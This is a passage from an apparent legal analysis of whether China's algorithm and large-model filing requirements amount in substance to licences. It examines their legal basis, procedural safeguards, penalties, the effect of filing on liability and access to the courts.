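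Finally, defenders of filing can argue that pressure from app stores is not an act of the authority. Article 39 binds the government, and a private company may set its own conditions for listing an app. This is a good answer to arguments that rest only on the 2023 removals or the later store policies. It would be weaker if regulators had told the stores to demand filings, but Wang Yuwei and Yang report no such instruction. The answer hardly matters for large-model filing, because the testing and the Chongqing order came from officials.

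Filing is therefore not a disguised licence for recommendation algorithms, at least under the current rules, but it largely is one for large models. Registration is harder to classify without better evidence of refusals or closures.

Testing chatbots before release may still be a good idea. Xu Xiaoming (2024), who studies administrative filing in general, warns in *行政备案适用范围的法律规制* that using filing too widely can lower the threshold for market entry too far and lead regulators to neglect supervision. If lawmakers think a chatbot is risky enough to need official approval, they can require approval by statute and set out the conditions for granting it.

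## Legal basis, procedural safeguards and legal consequences

If large-model filing is in substance a licence, a departmental rule cannot provide the legal basis it needs. A ministry has more freedom to impose a genuine filing duty, but it still needs some support in higher law.

### Who may create a licence

Four articles of the Administrative Licensing Law settle who may create a licence:

- Under Article 14, the national legislature may do so by statute. If there is no statute, the State Council may do so by administrative regulation or, when necessary, by decision. Unless a licence based on a decision is temporary, the State Council must promptly replace the decision with a regulation or ask the legislature for a statute.
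- Under Article 15, local people's congresses may fill the gap if there is neither a statute nor an administrative regulation. Failing that, a provincial government may create a temporary licence by rule, but needs a local regulation to keep it for more than a year.
- Under Article 16, lower-ranking instruments, including departmental rules, may spell out how an existing licence works. They may not add new licences or conditions that conflict with higher law.
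- Article 17 bars all other documents from creating licences.

Only Article 16 mentions departmental rules, so a ministry may set the details of an existing licence but may not create a new one, even temporarily. Otherwise it could decide for itself which companies need its approval. Article 13 of the 2021 Provisions respects this limit because it only requires services that carry online news to hold the existing news licence.

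The Interim Measures on generative AI are also a departmental rule, even though seven bodies issued them jointly. If large-model filing is a licence, the Measures therefore cannot provide its legal basis. The State Council could provide one through a regulation or a decision, because the Licensing Law allows licences for activities that directly affect national or public security.

### Whether existing statutes authorise filing

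A filing duty falls outside Articles 14 to 17, but the Legislation Law still bars departmental rules from adding to people's duties without a basis in a statute or a State Council regulation, decision or order.

The 2021 Provisions name three statutes and one State Council regulation as their basis. None of them mentions algorithm filing:

- The Cybersecurity Law imposes general security duties and puts the CAC in charge of coordinating supervision.
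- The Data Security Law requires companies that handle "important data" to send risk assessments to the authorities, but these concern the data.
- The Personal Information Protection Law comes closest. Companies must assess automated decision-making in advance and keep the report, but they need not submit it.
- The Internet Information Services Measures do create a filing duty, but for non-commercial websites.

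According to Wang Youhai, the rule implementing the website filing duty gives the authority twenty working days to file materials if they are complete. Article 25 of the 2021 Provisions uses nearly the same wording for algorithm filing, but with thirty days. Unlike algorithm filing, website filing has an express basis in a State Council regulation.

The CAC could reply that a rule may implement a statute even if the statute does not name every measure. If the law tells the CAC to supervise online security, asking companies which algorithms they run is a modest way to do it. This is a reasonable defence of requiring companies to submit a report after launch, but it is much less convincing for official tests before release.

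Newer legislation is no more specific about filing than the older statutes. The legislature added the first AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, although the draft amendment submitted that September contained nothing on AI, according to Caixin Global's *China amends cybersecurity law to add first ever AI clause* (2025). The new Article 20 requires the state to support AI innovation and strengthen ethical governance, risk prevention and security supervision. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes the article as a basis for later AI regulations, but notes that it contains no detailed compliance duties. The reference to "security supervision" could still strengthen the CAC's defence.

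A general AI law could expressly require algorithm filing, but its prospects are uncertain. According to Caixin Global, the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature, but the 2025 plan omitted it. The Legal 500 reports that the legislature's own plans for 2025 and 2026 still included AI legislation, but that no official draft had come out. As of December 2026, no statute appears to expressly require algorithm filing.

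### Limits on creating a filing duty

Wang proposes three principles for creating filing duties, the first of which is that they need a basis in law. He writes that scholars agree that documents ranking below rules cannot create these duties, but disagree about whether rules can. Some think they can, because filing does not directly affect anyone's substantive rights. Others think a ministry that creates a filing requirement by rule exceeds its powers, because the requirement adds a duty.

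Wang takes the stricter view that all three of his types of genuine filing should rest on a statute or regulation. Filing before an activity starts and substantive review afterwards both affect companies heavily, and even a simple notification is compulsory. He adds that bodies with public functions need such authority to process personal information, but this matters little for algorithm filings, which mostly concern companies.

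By this standard, the 2021 Provisions could not create a filing duty on their own authority. Wang cites figures showing that only about 22% of the filing matters run by State Council bodies rest on statutes or administrative regulations, while roughly three fifths rest on departmental rules. Practice is therefore far from his principle, and a challenge to algorithm filing on this ground would probably threaten many other filings.

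His second principle is subsidiarity: the state should not require filing where the market or an industry association can deal with the problem. Algorithm filing probably satisfies this principle, since competition gives companies little reason to tell regulators how a trending list works. The third principle, administrative efficiency, requires achieving the aim with the least burden. This is harder to satisfy for chatbots, because their providers may have to file an algorithm, complete large-model filing and submit an assessment to the police.

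Wang also thinks filing works only where supervision after the event is well developed. He gives the example of carbon trading, where seven pilot areas began using filing in 2013 although such supervision was still immature, and he considers a licence safer there. The same reasoning could justify a licence for chatbots, provided that a body with the legal authority to create one does so.

Xu Xiaoming has the opposite worry, that filing is too weak. He warns of lower entry thresholds, passive supervision, and soft methods that can erode regulators' authority. He would limit the use of filing according to four elements: who is subject to it, how it affects the allocation of public resources, how well it controls risk, and what information it involves. The last two matter most here. Filing suits algorithms that regulators mainly need to know about, but not those whose release they must be able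 to prevent.

Wang Youhai's *法治化营商环境背景下行政备案事项清单的制度建构* (2024) proposes that official lists of filing matters state the type and legal basis of each entry, and that the public take part in drawing them up. Under this proposal, the CAC would have to state whether its review of large-model filings is formal or substantive, and which law permits it.

### Filing in the draft AI laws

Two groups of scholars have drafted AI laws that would give filing a statutory basis. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is a translation of a text by a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Under this model law, anyone who develops or provides AI on a negative list must first get a licence. Providers of all other AI file within ten working days after launch, much as they do now.

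The second version, which MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) dates to April 2024, narrowed the filing duty. In *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), by Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues, Zhou, who works at the Academy, explains that providers outside the negative list would have to file only if their service reached a certain number of users, and pure developers would not have to file at all. The third version, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, also includes licensing that varies with risk.

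Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, rely mainly on filing instead. Their Article 49 leaves licences to other laws and regulations. Article 53 requires "critical AI" to be filed after an official notice. Critical AI includes systems in critical information infrastructure, systems that significantly affect people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain scale.

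The term "public opinion attributes" is so vague that companies now have to guess whether they must file. The notice would spare them from guessing. The model law separates filing from permission better. Under it, a chatbot would need approval only if it was on the negative list, and its provider could then cite published licensing conditions.

Neither text empowers the authority to refuse a filing. Under the model law, the authority must, within ten working days, tell the provider to supply anything missing. Under Zhang and colleagues' Article 53, it has thirty working days to file the materials or ask for more. Cheng Ying, another contributor to the 2024 symposium, suggests simpler procedures and fewer items for small companies, because identical duties favour large ones.

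### Procedural safeguards

*生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, a 2025 article in the social science journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, finds that authorities do not adequately perform their own filing duties. Besides confirmed duties to receive files and check the procedure, it proposes that they should:

- follow a better procedure for receiving files
- tell providers clearly what they need to supply or correct
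- apply different review standards to different classes of filing

The article also proposes flexible filing periods and would let companies with good credit ratings file based on a written commitment. This would speed up filing, but a poor credit rating could become a new obstacle for a company whose filing the authority has no power to refuse.

The duty to say what is missing would help most, because companies reported in 2023 that they were repeatedly asked for material. The Licensing Law already requires the authority to tell licence applicants once, within five days, everything they need to correct. If it does not, the application counts as accepted. The authority must also give written reasons for a refusal and explain how to challenge it. Officials can avoid these duties by calling a procedure a "filing", while keeping much of the control that a licence gives them.

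Wang wants filing authorities to publish their legal basis, hear the filer's views, explain defects and give reasons for refusals. He also calls for periodic evaluation of each filing scheme and a clear route to a remedy. The algorithm filing rules, as written, do better than many of the schemes he criticises. The 2021 Provisions cover changes and cancellations as well as first filings, and Article 25 sets a deadline and requires the authority to give reasons. But the Provisions do not mention a hearing or a remedy, and they leave open what happens if the authority misses its deadline.

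Article 29 of the Provisions requires people who take part in security assessments and inspections to keep trade secrets confidential, but does not mention officials who handle filings. The Data Security Law narrows this gap by requiring state bodies to keep confidential the business data they learn of in their work. Zhang and colleagues would close the gap for AI by requiring officials to keep confidential any trade secrets and personal information they learn of while supervising it.

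An Jincheng (2023) argues in *算法透明层次论* that disclosure that helps people understand and trust the systems affecting them should give way less easily to trade secrets than disclosure that serves as evidence or helps improve an algorithm. On this reasoning, the CAC can keep the technical self-assessment in the filing private but should publish a description that an ordinary user can learn something from. Many published entries fall well short of this.

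### Penalties and the effect of a completed filing

Under the 2021 Provisions, a filer that completes the process receives a number and a public entry, and must display both. Separate articles set out the penalties.

Article 31 applies to providers that fail to file, update their filing or display their filing number. Unless a statute or regulation provides otherwise, the authorities warn or publicly criticise the provider and order it to correct the breach by a deadline. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they order it to suspend information updates and fine it RMB 10,000 to 100,000.

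If a provider obtains a filing by concealing facts or submitting false materials, the authority revokes the filing under Article 33 and issues a warning or public criticism. In serious cases, the provider faces the same suspension and fine as under Article 31. Article 31 gives providers that have not filed a chance to correct the breach first, but Article 33 does not.

Revocation does not show that the filing was a permission, because an authority can also strike a false entry from a record. Article 31 also does not provide for closing a service merely because its provider has not filed, although one would expect it to if filing were a condition of market entry. The generative AI rules are harsher, since Article 21 of the Interim Measures allows the authorities to suspend the service itself if a provider refuses to correct a breach or the case is serious.

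These suspensions raise another problem of legal basis. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, a departmental rule may create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines. An order to stop updating or offering an app looks more like a restriction on business, which needs a higher-ranking law. The CAC could answer that the order only stops an ongoing breach and is not a penalty. That argument is easier to accept for a short suspension than for an open-ended one.

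Wang recommends mild measures first and heavier ones for companies that do not comply, and Article 31 of the 2021 Provisions largely follows this pattern. He also wants authorities to be liable for delay, failing to give reasons and adding their own conditions, but the Provisions' chapter on liability covers only providers.

The model law seems to copy Article 33 without adjusting it to the model law's own penalties. A provider that files false information faces a fine of at most RMB 100,000, while one that does not file and refuses to correct this could be fined up to RMB 1 million, or in a serious case up to RMB 50 million or 4% of its annual revenue. A company in trouble would therefore be better off filing false information than not filing.

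### Whether a filing number affects liability

Neither the 2021 Provisions nor the Interim Measures makes filing a defence against claims by third parties. Suppose a filed chatbot falsely tells users that a named doctor has lost their licence, and the doctor sues. The provider might argue that its filing number shields it from liability because the state has reviewed the service. This argument fails for ordinary algorithm filing, because the authority checked only that the file was complete. It is stronger for large-model filing, but officials test only a sample of answers, and the provider may have changed the model since.

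A more modest argument is that filing is evidence of care. This matters if liability depends on fault, as *生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权责任的体系解构与制度重构* proposes for generative AI providers. Under its proposal, providers would have to prevent harm actively as well as respond to complaints. A court applying that standard could learn much from a provider's self-assessment, test results and safety measures, but the filing number would add little. The file can also be used against the provider, for example if the provider had identified false statements about real people as a risk and done nothing about it.

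One argument against letting filing affect liability is that filing is a duty owed to the state. In its strongest form, this argument also protects providers that have not filed, because a failure to file rarely causes the harm. Under Zhang and colleagues' draft, a provider is liable if its AI causes damage and it has failed to fulfil its obligations under the law. Courts would need to require a link between the failure and the damage, or a provider that filed late could be liable for harm it could not have prevented. For critical AI, the provider would have to prove that it was not at fault, so its filed documents would become more valuable as evidence.

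The two drafts also reduce or waive penalties for companies with effective compliance systems, whether or not they have a filing number. Civil courts could sensibly do the same by giving weight to the safety work described in a file, but not to the filing number.

### Access to reconsideration and the courts

A company can challenge an official decision by asking a higher authority to review it (administrative reconsideration) or by suing. The Administrative Litigation Law expressly allows suits over refusals of licences. The Supreme People's Court's 2018 interpretation of that law excludes suits over acts that have no actual effect on rights and duties, so an authority that has refused a filing would want the court to treat filing as a factual act.

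| Category | Can a departmental rule create the duty? | Permitted review | Reconsideration and courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual act | Only with a basis in higher law, because the company still has a duty to file | Completeness | Doubtful, unless the refusal has an actual effect |
| Act without a settled form | No, according to Wang, without a statute or regulation behind it | Depends on the type of filing | Yes, according to Wang |
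| Confirmation | Only with a basis in higher law | Truth of the fact or status confirmed | Yes |
| Licence | No | Whether the applicant meets the legal conditions | Yes |

Wang argues that most filing rules set out a procedure and a time limit, so the legal effects follow from the rules and courts should be able to review them. The Supreme People's Court's list of case types names licences and confirmations but not filings. He reports that courts still often treat filing as a separate case type.

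The judgments Wang cites concern kinds of filing other than algorithm filing. In 2016 a Zhongshan court held that the authority checks whether materials are complete and in the required form, not whether they are true or lawful. In 2019 a Guangzhou court accepted a stricter standard of "prudent review". Wang also cites a 2016 judgment of the Shandong High Court to support his view that notification filing does not directly affect the filer's rights. A filing authority could use that point to argue that a court should not hear a case.

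No judgment on a refused algorithm filing appears to have been published. The other cases show that a court might well hear a challenge to such a refusal, but they do not establish how closely it would examine the authority's decision.

### When a filing is refused

In a hypothetical case, a company launches a short-video app with a personalised feed and files the algorithm eight working days later. The provincial office refuses the filing within the thirty-day limit because the self-assessment "does not adequately address addiction".

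The company should first find out what this means. If the self-assessment form has a section on addiction and the company left it blank, the file is incomplete and Article 25 supports the refusal. If the company filled in the section and officials found its answer unconvincing, they have judged the content. Their concern may be justified, because Article 8 of the 2021 Provisions forbids algorithms that induce addiction. But they should then use Article 28, which allows them to inspect the service and order corrections by a deadline.

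In the meantime, the feed can keep running because the Provisions do not prohibit an unfiled service. Regulators can still warn the company and order it to correct its filing, but a fine would be hard to justify while it is trying in good faith to comply.

If the company sues, the authority can argue that the refusal changed nothing because the app is still online. The company's best answer is that the refusal leaves it in breach of Article 24 and open to penalties under Article 31, which is an actual effect even if filing is otherwise only record-keeping. The company would have a good case on these facts, and if the court agrees, it can set aside the refusal and order a new decision.

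The company could also argue that the Provisions could not lawfully create the duty. This argument is riskier because Chinese courts cannot strike down a departmental rule, though they need not apply one that conflicts with higher law. Courts can examine lower-ranking documents on which a decision relies, so the company would have a better chance of successfully challenging an unpublished checklist or a local guide than the Provisions.

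A chatbot company that fails the provincial test has more at stake, because it may be unable to launch at all. It can show an actual effect more easily, and it has a strong argument that the test is a licence without a legal basis. But winning on that ground would establish only that the company does not need a filing number, and an app store might still refuse to list the chatbot without one.
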